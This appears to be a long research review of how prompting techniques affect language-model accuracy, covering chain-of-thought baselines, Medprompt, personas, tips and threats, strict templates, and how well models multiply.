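The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the direct-answer baseline as much as on the reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) argue that most published baselines are seriously flawed because many models write out their reasoning even when told to give only the answer. The baseline then includes some of the effect that researchers are trying to measure.

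Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that only four had prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answers. They then compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

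The researchers tested both baselines and a prompt with "Let's think step by step" on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with up to 35 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language). They used 24 prompt templates for each condition so that the results wouldn't depend on one lucky wording.

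A requested answer counted as long if it had more than 16 tokens. Across the 29 models, 43% of requested answers were long on each of the two mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. One Qwen model, told to give only the final answer to a problem about dividing 10 by two-thirds, began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal.

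Some long answers contained no reasoning. Another language model evaluated a sample of 2,525 answers, and human raters checked some of its judgements. The model found a step towards the solution in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in no more than 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question.

The reasoning clearly improved accuracy. On MATH-500, the panel's long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% when forced to answer at once and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

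Small changes to the request also affected how often models reasoned. Almost every answer on GSM8K was long when the prompt did not mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Accuracy under the requested baseline rose and fell with the amount of reasoning, but accuracy under the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% for all six wordings tested.

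Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics tests. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The requested baseline can therefore be misleading, because someone who saw only the 2.7-point gain might decide that written reasoning was hardly worth using.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

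Ariel and colleagues propose a simple way to connect the two numbers. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. The requested accuracy is then a weighted average of the two:

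R = wC + (1 − w)F

The gain over the requested baseline is C − R, which works out as:

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

So the gain over the forced baseline, multiplied by the share of short answers, should equal the gain over the requested baseline. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the 398 questions. Multiplying its 16.0-point gain over the forced baseline by the remaining 21% gives about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured over the requested baseline. Most of the gap between 2.7 and 16.0 therefore came from reasoning the model did after being told not to.

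The method needs no answer key, because w comes from the lengths of the replies. The table gives the results for Qwen4-Max on the 100 questions per test that all the models shared.

| Test | Long requested answers (w) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
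| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correction works well for this model on mathematics, partly because all 80 of its long answers in the judged sample contained reasoning. It is rougher for the 29 smaller models, whose long answers were less accurate than their chain-of-thought answers, but it still helped identify which models gain most. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more. On MATH-500, the forced and requested baselines ranked 84 of the 406 pairs differently, and the correction reduced this to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48.

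The correction failed on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers had held this test back until they finished their other analyses. The two baselines again disagreed about some pairs, and the correction raised the number from 84 to 88. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a reply of more than 16 tokens is often just an answer, and only 20% of the long replies contained reasoning. Raising the limit to 64 tokens did not solve the problem, because the higher limit missed most of the replies that contained reasoning. There was also little to correct, because chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA. Small differences were therefore enough to reorder the models. Qwen4-Max's good result on this test means little, since almost none of its replies were long.

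### What the baseline changes

Which models appear to benefit from reasoning depends on the baseline. Meincke and colleagues, whose direct prompt was a requested baseline, concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is most useful for older or smaller models that do not reason by default. Across the panel of 29 models, Ariel and colleagues found that the gain on MATH-500 rose by about one point for every extra point of forced accuracy. Under the requested baseline, the gain hardly rose with accuracy. That baseline understated how much better models benefited, because it already included more of their reasoning.

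This does not overturn the Wharton results, which come from different models and questions, but it changes how to interpret them. Models such as o3-mini reason before they reply, so even their "direct" answers came after hidden reasoning. Their gain of about 3% shows that the instruction to think step by step added little, but not how much the reasoning itself helped.

The baseline can reverse the direction of an effect. Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions, with answers only, in front of each GSM8K problem. Under the requested baseline, the examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points because they nearly stopped the models from reasoning, with the share of long answers falling from 43.7% to 4.0%. Under the forced baseline, answers contained no reasoning with or without the examples, and the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. A developer who saw only the first result might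 conclude that examples confuse newer models, when the examples had led the models to leave out their working. Tests that compare many prompting techniques at once can have the same problem.

Neither baseline is right for every purpose. A team that plans to ask its model for short answers should measure accuracy with that request, because its users will get those answers. The forced baseline also has side effects. One Qwen model rarely reasoned in its requested answers, yet its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% when asked for the answer to 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. For teams that do not know how they will deploy a model, Ariel and colleagues suggest using each baseline for half of the trial questions. On all four tests, this reduced the worst loss from choosing the wrong models.

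### Separating the instruction from the reasoning

*Thinking Inertia* (October 2026) helps settle what has happened to each of the two beliefs from 2022. Lei, Lin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their thinking modes switched off or, for one model, set to the minimum. On mathematics problems that required a written answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned explicitly in 99.9% of its replies without being asked to.

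They then told the models to answer directly, without reasoning. On the same kind of problem, the share of replies with reasoning fell from almost 100% to 62%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. For the four models that allowed it, they also wrote the start of the answer themselves, much as in the forced baseline, and average accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 32.8%. The strict scoring counted only the first answer, even if the model corrected itself afterwards. But accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by only 9 points under the same treatment, so most of the loss probably came from the missing steps.

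The belief that a prompt must ask for reasoning is mostly out of date. Reasoning models reason without being asked, and so do many ordinary instruction-tuned models when given a mathematics problem. The main exceptions are older or smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and models that have thinking switched off and must choose from a fixed set of options. In the second case, Lei and colleagues found that most models often gave only an answer, and that adding "Think step by step" usually restored the reasoning. This may not be worth doing, because suppressing the reasoning had reduced accuracy only slightly on such questions.

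Written reasoning still improves answers to problems with several steps, even though the best models can now do much more without it. Confusing this with the belief that models need to be told to reason can lead to worse answers. A developer who reads that chain-of-thought prompting has lost its value can safely delete "think step by step" from most prompts. But if the developer also adds "give only the answer" to save time, or limits replies to a few words, the model may not write out the reasoning that made the instruction unnecessary.

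## Testing examples, personas, threats and long templates again

Few practitioners relied on "think step by step" alone. A serious prompt in 2023 might also contain solved examples, an expert role and a list of rules, and a program might send it several times and compare the answers. When this combination raised a model's score, it was hard to tell which part had caused the improvement and was therefore worth keeping for the next model.

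### Medprompt on GPT-4 and o1

The best-documented package is Medprompt, which a team at Microsoft built for GPT-4. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompting alone could match models that other teams had trained specially on medicine. Their main test was MedQA, 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in the prompt, and the specialist model Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%.

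Medprompt first has GPT-4 work through a large set of practice questions, writing an explanation and an answer for each. The program discards every question GPT-4 got wrong, since the explanation is probably wrong too, and stores the rest. When a new question arrives, the program finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's explanations, and GPT-4 then reasons and answers. The program does this five times and takes the most common answer. It shuffles the answer options each time because GPT-4 is slightly more likely to choose options in some positions.

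This raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%. When the researchers added the techniques one at a time, written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled voting added 2.2 points each. They warned that these gains depend on the order in which they added the techniques. In a simpler version without voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own explanations and 83.8% when they used explanations written by clinicians.

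Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. On exams in other subjects, including law, accounting and philosophy, it raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a prompt without examples. The team had also set aside a fifth of each medical test until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest. Medprompt therefore looked like a general way to improve a language model's performance.

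OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it the MedQA questions with a plain prompt and no examples, and it scored 96.0%. To check that it had not memorised a well-known test, they also used 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after o1's training data ended. On these, o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

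The team then tried parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Putting five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its accuracy on MedQA. On the other tests, examples mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy. Voting over several attempts with shuffled answer options still helped on every test. Describing the task in more detail helped slightly.

Developers had trained one of Medprompt's three main parts, the written reasoning, into the model. The examples had become a hindrance. The voting still worked, which makes sense because even a model that reasons well can vary randomly between attempts, and voting corrects for that.

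Asking o1-preview for more effort also made a difference. One prompt said there was an emergency and the model should answer as fast as possible, and another told it to take all the time it needed. The second prompt produced more hidden reasoning and generally higher accuracy. That prompt also said the user would be "very sad" about a hasty wrong answer, so the experiment cannot separate the request for more work from the emotional appeal.

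Medprompt remained useful after o1-preview came out. On the whole of MedQA, GPT-4o with a few examples scored roughly 88% for about $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt scored roughly 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with five votes scored roughly 96% for about $500. A customer who could not afford the $500 option still had a reason to use Medprompt. On one set of clinical questions, GPT-4 with Medprompt beat o1-preview by 95.8% to 93.6%.

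Examples also don't harm every reasoning model. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 graded product reviews much better when given thirty examples. Those examples showed where one grade ends and the next begins, which a description can leave unclear. In a multiple-choice medical question, the kind of answer needed is already clear.

### Test results matter more than wording

Software researchers had developed their own prompt-engineering methods, many for ChatGPT-3.5. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) retested 11 published methods on GPT-4o and o1-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*.

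GPT-4o solved 90.4% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval with a plain prompt, and o1-mini solved 93.9%. The most successful method on GPT-4o was AgentCoder, which uses one model call to write the program and another to design tests for it, then runs the tests and sends any failures back for repair. It raised GPT-4o's score to 96.3% and o1-mini's to 95.1%.

To find out why AgentCoder helped, Wang and colleagues kept its prompts but removed the test results and the rounds of repair. GPT-4o's score dropped to 87.8%, below its score with the plain prompt. The benefit had come from running the code, and the elaborate roles contributed nothing without it. In writing code and translating it between programming languages, every method that clearly beat a simple prompt on o1-mini also used test results.

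The methods had a different effect on a writing task, in which the models described a piece of code in one sentence and another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. In "expert prompting", the model first describes an expert who would be good at the task, and that description becomes its system prompt. For Java code, this raised GPT-4o's average grade from 4.14 to 4.44 but lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.98. Asking the models to criticise and correct their own descriptions raised GPT-4o's average to 4.42 and lowered o1-mini's to 3.76.

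These results show that a team moving from GPT-4o to o1-mini in 2024 could have made its own results worse by reusing its prompts. They compare two kinds of model that OpenAI sold at the same time, though, so they do not show a technique becoming less effective from one version to the next.

### Do examples lose their value?

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested ageing more directly by comparing an older and a newer model from each of three families. The tasks were to write Python functions from real projects, many of which depend on other code in the project. The researchers started with 218 tasks and dropped 23 because they could not extract usable code from every reply. They ran each of the remaining 195 three times with each prompt.

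The plain prompt only described the task. A second prompt added two examples of inputs and outputs, and a third asked for step-by-step reasoning. A fourth, called contrastive chain-of-thought, gave two good examples with reasoning and two wrong explanations, which the researchers made by shuffling the variables and numbers in correct explanations. The last told the model to express its reasoning in code. The table gives the average number of tasks solved with the plain prompt and how much each of the other prompts changed that number.

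| Model | Plain prompt | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

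Rudyk and colleagues argue that newer GPT models gain less from prompting techniques, while Qwen models still benefit substantially.

Their results support only part of this. Examples added about 3% for GPT-4o, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5. But step-by-step prompting helped neither model, so its benefit could not have shrunk. Contrastive prompting helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5, and reasoning in code harmed GPT-4o less. In the Qwen family, the older model did worse with examples than without them, so the newer model cannot have continued to benefit. The newer model gained fewer than two tasks from examples, while its score with the plain prompt varied from 69 to 75 between runs.

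An earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, which Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated, casts doubt on the GPT result too. On the same 195 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.7% to 51.6%, or by nearly eight tasks, which is about what GPT-3.5 gained in the repeat. GPT-4o also solved about 13 fewer tasks on average in the repeat than in the original, a larger difference than any effect of prompting in the table.

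As the researchers acknowledge, size could also explain any change between the two Mistral models. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and the older model has 7 billion. Another limitation is that all six models date from 2024 or earlier.

The pattern is clearer across types of prompt. Both prompts with examples helped every model except the older Qwen. The two that only told the model how to reason produced a clear improvement in just one model, Mistral 7B. If a description leaves open what a function is supposed to do, even a very capable model can't work that out, but examples of inputs and outputs can settle it.

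### When strict rules become a handicap

Prompt writers also used rules to stop a model from making known mistakes. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a strict template of this kind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The template called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, ignore common sense and outside knowledge, and show all its arithmetic. Khan compared this template with the question alone and with a simple request to think step by step.

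| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Strict template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this a "prompting inversion", in which rules that guide a weaker model hold back a stronger one. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o accounted for the absent guests twice and calculated too few bags. With the strict template, it took the problem literally and got the right answer.

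The same literalness caused errors on GPT-5. Another problem describes one phone as "two times older" than another, which most people understand as twice as old. Under the strict template, GPT-5 added twice the newer phone's age to that age, making the older phone three times as old.

The evidence for the first half of the inversion is weak. GPT-4o solved four more problems out of 100 with the strict template, with one attempt at each. Even if the template had corrected four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, chance would produce a split that uneven between two equally good prompts about one time in eight.

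Grading may also have favoured the strict template. The grading program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only that template asked for. If it found neither those words nor a special box around the answer, it took the last number in the reply. A correct reply ending in "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would then be read as 40 and marked wrong.

The result for GPT-5 is harder to attribute to chance because it comes from 1,317 problems, and the grading should have helped the strict template there too. GPT-5 made more errors with the template than with the simple step-by-step prompt, but it made 79 errors with both the template and the bare question.

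Some details of the study are also inconsistent. Khan presents one reply as an error of the simple prompt, but it reaches the correct answer, and the GPT-5 version in the study is dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The inversion is plausible and matches developers' warnings about old instructions, but this study alone does not establish it.

### Five techniques with the same effect

A larger experiment suggests that the choice between elaborate techniques matters little. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, about 4,300 in all, on subjects ranging from medicine to faults in industrial sensors. Eight models answered without built-in reasoning, and four open-weight models answered with their reasoning turned on.

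The models without built-in reasoning averaged 48.3% when the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. Five techniques raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points. Two were requests to think step by step, one plain and one with the words "as a reliability engineer" added. The other three were requests to plan first, to reason inductively, and to make up and answer similar questions before the real one. The differences among the five were too small to distinguish from chance.

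All five let the model write something before it answers. The comparison prompt asked for only a letter, so the gain of about four points mainly measures the value of reasoning over not reasoning, which is the baseline problem from the previous section. The expert role and the plan added no measurable gain beyond that. Repeating the prompt, which gives the model more to read without asking it to write more, slightly lowered accuracy.

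None of the five techniques helped the four reasoning models, and none changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points compared with the direct prompt. Another technique, which had the model write a background document and then answer from it, lowered the reasoning models' accuracy by 2.95 points.

Turning on built-in reasoning mattered much more than the prompt for some models. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1 points.

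Preet and colleagues did not adjust the techniques to each model, so careful tuning might produce larger gains. They also tested commercial reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 with only the direct prompt. Like several earlier researchers, they found that grading could change scores by more than the effect they were measuring. The technique with made-up questions produces several answers in one reply, and its score would have changed by more than 30 points if the grading program had read the first answer instead of the last.

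### Expert personas

Both users and companies assign models personas, which takes only one line. The default system prompt for ChatGPT has included "You are a helpful assistant", and many prompting guides recommend telling the model it is an expert in the subject. The reasoning seems natural, since a lawyer should answer a legal question better than someone without legal training.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions. The personas were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother and friend. The models came from four open-weight families, and later versions of the paper added models from 2024. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). A control prompt contained only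 the question.

No persona produced significantly higher accuracy than the control. Most made no difference, and some lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" for a Mistral model. Larger models were not consistently more or less sensitive to personas. More personas lowered accuracy for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model than for its smaller version, while none of the 162 personas had a measurable effect on two Qwen2.5 models, one about ten times the size of the other.

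Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than roles that did not. This may explain why people see a benefit when they compare a good role with a bad one, but using no role works just as well. *Principled Personas* (2025), a later study, reports that expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, and that irrelevant roles often lowered performance on every model. With very specialised expert roles, one Gemma model did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many.

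Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best persona for each question would raise accuracy considerably, but this requires knowing the answers. If a model guessed at random among four options and made an independent guess for each of ten personas, at least one guess would be right on 94% of questions, even though no persona improved the model's accuracy. When the researchers tried to predict the best persona in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

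These tests score only whether an answer is right, but a persona can change other qualities of the answer too. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tried 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that average scores understate their effects. A role can make an answer more cautious and better structured but also wordier and heavier on jargon, and these gains and losses can cancel out in an overall grade. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a recent study, PRISM, found that expert personas helped on tasks that depend on how a model has learnt to behave but hurt factual recall. This fits the GPT-4o results, where code descriptions earned higher grades with an expert prompt.

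### Tips, threats and politeness

Other tricks treat the model as a person who might try harder. A social media post in late 2023 suggested that ChatGPT gives better answers if the user offers a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using offers from $1 to $1,000 "for a perfect response" and a prompt that refused to tip.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested whether promising money to a range of models improved their accuracy on the kind of tasks that economists use to study human effort. The promise had no significant effect, whether or not the prompt also told the model to act as a human participant. The paper also compared results for each model and task separately, in case gains in some were hiding losses in others, and still concluded that the promise had no effect.

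In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model rated its motivation before doing a task. Offering money raised the rating from 81.0 to 85.0 but slightly lowered the performance score, from 5.11 to 5.01. An appeal to guilt raised the rating to 89.8 but left performance unchanged. The model had learnt what people say when someone offers them money or makes them feel guilty. A user could easily mistake an eager reply for a better one.

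Threats do no better than flattery or politeness. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions in several tones, repeating each test ten times. The model averaged 88.72% with threats, 88.63% with flattery and 88.47% with very polite wording. The highest and lowest of these averages differ by less than two questions. Repeating the very polite test unchanged produced a much wider range of scores, from 87.72% to 89.82%.

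Wharton researchers Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness in more detail in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, starting one prompt with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked each question 100 times with each prompt, then counted how many questions each model answered correctly every time, at least 90 times, and at least 51 times.

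Politeness made no significant difference in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in a majority of attempts was 6.6 percentage points higher when the prompt said "please" than when it gave an order. On GPT-4o, the same measure was 4 points higher with the order, though that could have been due to chance. Since the differences ran in opposite directions on the two models, there is little reason to expect either wording to help on a third.

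On individual questions, "please" sometimes made a large difference, raising GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one and lowering it by 63 on another. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, but politeness may not have caused them. The experiment had no third wording that was equally polite, and other researchers have found that almost any rewording helps with some questions and hurts with others.

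Telling the model how to format its answer made a more reliable difference. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The share answered correctly in a majority of attempts barely changed, so the instruction made the models more consistent without making them noticeably better at science.

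### Tricks that expired and tricks that never worked

Showing that a trick has stopped working requires a fair test on an older model as well as a new one, because a trick that has no effect on the new model may never have worked. Medprompt's examples were tested on both. They helped GPT-4 on MedQA, and much the same team found that examples hurt o1-preview on the same questions.

Tips and threats became popular through anecdotes, and the tests described here give no sign of a general benefit that newer models have lost. The same is true of using expert personas to get facts right. Zheng and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a model from 2022, and the personas gave it no significant advantage either.

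Before instruction tuning, giving a model a role could help establish the task. The "masterful French translator" in Reynolds and McDonell's prompt probably helped the GPT-3 model Curie only by indicating that the text was a translation, since labels naming the languages worked just as well. With an instruction-tuned model, a simple request is enough to establish the task, so the belief that a role helps in this way is out of date. The belief that an expert title makes a model more knowledgeable may never have been true.

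A trick that does nothing can still appear to work, because people often try one after a bad answer. If a model gets a question right half the time, a user who offers it a tip after each wrong answer will see the next attempt succeed half the time. Asking again without the tip would succeed just as often, but few people run that comparison. Others may happen to test a trick on a question where a small change of wording makes a large difference, and then assume it will help everywhere.

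A role can still be worth including for reasons other than accuracy. When Khojah and colleagues told models to act as software developers who follow best practices, the resulting code had fewer stylistic faults and looked more like human-written code, but it was no more likely to pass its tests.

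## Arithmetic: which failures ended and which remain

The belief that language models cannot do arithmetic was much better founded than the belief in tips and threats, because in 2023 anyone could confirm it in a minute. In *Response for mathematical request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user recommended a calculator and wrote, "Assume that any calculations provided by GPT is wrong by default". The user reasoned that a model generates likely text, while a calculation may have only one right answer.

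In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. With larger numbers, accuracy fell almost to zero. To test whether the models only needed more training on multiplication, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems. It then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed on larger ones. Adding written steps to the training examples did not fix this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

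Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were piecing together fragments of calculations from their training data instead of following a general procedure. In support, they found that the fragments needed for a problem were more common in the training data when the model got it right.

Later that year, *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023) presented MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the paper's results showed the opposite of its title. On what Marcus called five-digit multiplication, MathGLM scored 85%, GPT-4 about 7% and ChatGPT about 5%. MathGLM's score fell to 41% at 12 digits, while a pocket calculator would get every problem right. Marcus argued that language models do well on problems similar to their training examples but never learn what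 multiplication is.

The scores that Marcus cited come from a test that mixed several operations, and GPT-4's percentages are consistent with only about 30 problems per length. A separate test in the same paper covered multiplication alone. GPT-4 scored 99.4% with two-digit numbers, 30.3% with three, 5.3% with four and zero with five, so the figures Marcus cited slightly overstated its ability to multiply. But it scored 94.1% on five-digit addition. Even in 2023, it was too broad to say that GPT-4 could not do arithmetic, though it was about right that it could not multiply long numbers.

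### Why long numbers are hard

People line numbers up by their last digit before adding them, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 receive numbers in groups of three digits counted from the front, according to *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026). The number 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 4,560 in that number but for 456 in 123456, so the model has to work out what each token is worth from the length of the whole number.

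The order of writing causes a second difficulty. A person adds from the right and carries to the left, but a model that answers immediately has to write the leftmost digit first. The sum 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, while 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. The first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers, so the model has to work out every carry before it writes anything.

Multiplication also requires the model to keep many intermediate results. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for one factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. Each column k of the answer collects the products of all digit pairs whose positions add up to k:

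sₖ = the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

The carry from the column before is added to sₖ. The last digit of the total goes in that column, and the rest carries over to the next. For 12 × 34, the columns are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 = 3. The 10 leaves a 0 and carries 1, which gives 408. Two four-digit numbers have 16 digit pairs, and the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of them, either directly or through carries.

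In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got less than 1% right, and a twelve-layer one did no better. They then trained a two-layer network on examples that included the intermediate steps, and removed more of those steps in each round until only the question and answer were left. This network got 100% right without writing any steps.

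The researchers found that the successful network computed products of digit pairs, stored them at earlier positions in the text and fetched the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. The network with ordinary training learnt the digits near both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. Both networks read and wrote numbers with the lowest digit first, which put the carries in a convenient order, so storing partial products is a separate difficulty from ordering the carries. Training the failed network to also predict the running total raised its accuracy to 99%, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute.

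*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It argues that the distant connections come from writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. This is a good argument that multiplication itself is simple, but language models receive numbers in a single line. Bai and colleagues used tiny networks, so their experiments show that ordinary training can miss the method, but not that a large model cannot learn it.

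### Multiplication since GPT-4

Some large models could already multiply four-digit numbers by then. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo and one of Bai's co-authors, had tested two OpenAI models a year earlier. Deng reported in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits.

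Deng still considered this a major flaw. Deng told the University of Waterloo that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten, while a model often cannot multiply numbers longer than those in its training data. But the belief that language models cannot multiply four-digit numbers was out of date by the autumn of 2024, and Deng's report appeared within two months of o1-preview's release. Many people took longer to notice. About a year later, the Chicago institute's summary of the Bai paper still said that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. The paper itself listed GPT-4 and a Llama model as failures, but noted that some recent commercial models succeed, possibly by using tools.

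An informal test shows further progress. In *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, S. Anand gave 50 models seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, several of OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, got the first six right, but no model got the seventh. Reasoning models did not always do better than others. DeepSeek-R1 got only two right, while DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, got five. Anand's June 2026 update, in *LLM Mental Math*, reports five attempts at each multiplication. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were right all 35 times, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was right 10 times.

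Anand's test has only seven pairs of numbers, and most of them are runs of consecutive digits, which probably appear in training text more often than random numbers do. This may be why GPT-4o solved a six-digit problem in Anand's test after struggling with four-digit problems in Deng's. In 2025, the answer key was also wrong for the hardest problem, the nine-digit one. Its product has 18 digits, more than the programming language JavaScript stores exactly, so the program rounded it and could have marked a correct answer wrong. Anand fixed the key but did not rerun the older models. The perfect scores from 2026 are still valid, but some model may have already solved the nine-digit problem in 2025.

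Scores vary much more when models have to answer at once. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave models ten solved examples and then asked for four-digit products with reasoning disabled. They were mainly studying whether filler text helps, but at baseline GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. They warn against using these scores to rank models, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. Even so, the best scores are far above GPT-4's 5.3% in 2023, so the belief is out of date for some models even when they answer directly.

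A model that is highly accurate at multiplication can still make mistakes on small numbers. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured how far models get before their first error. Told to answer with only the integer, GPT-5.2 was right on every product up to 126 × 126, but it then gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. An older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, but it made its first mistake when one factor reached 43. The point of first error is unstable because a single mistake determines it. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it ranged from 27 to 44 depending on how the request was worded.

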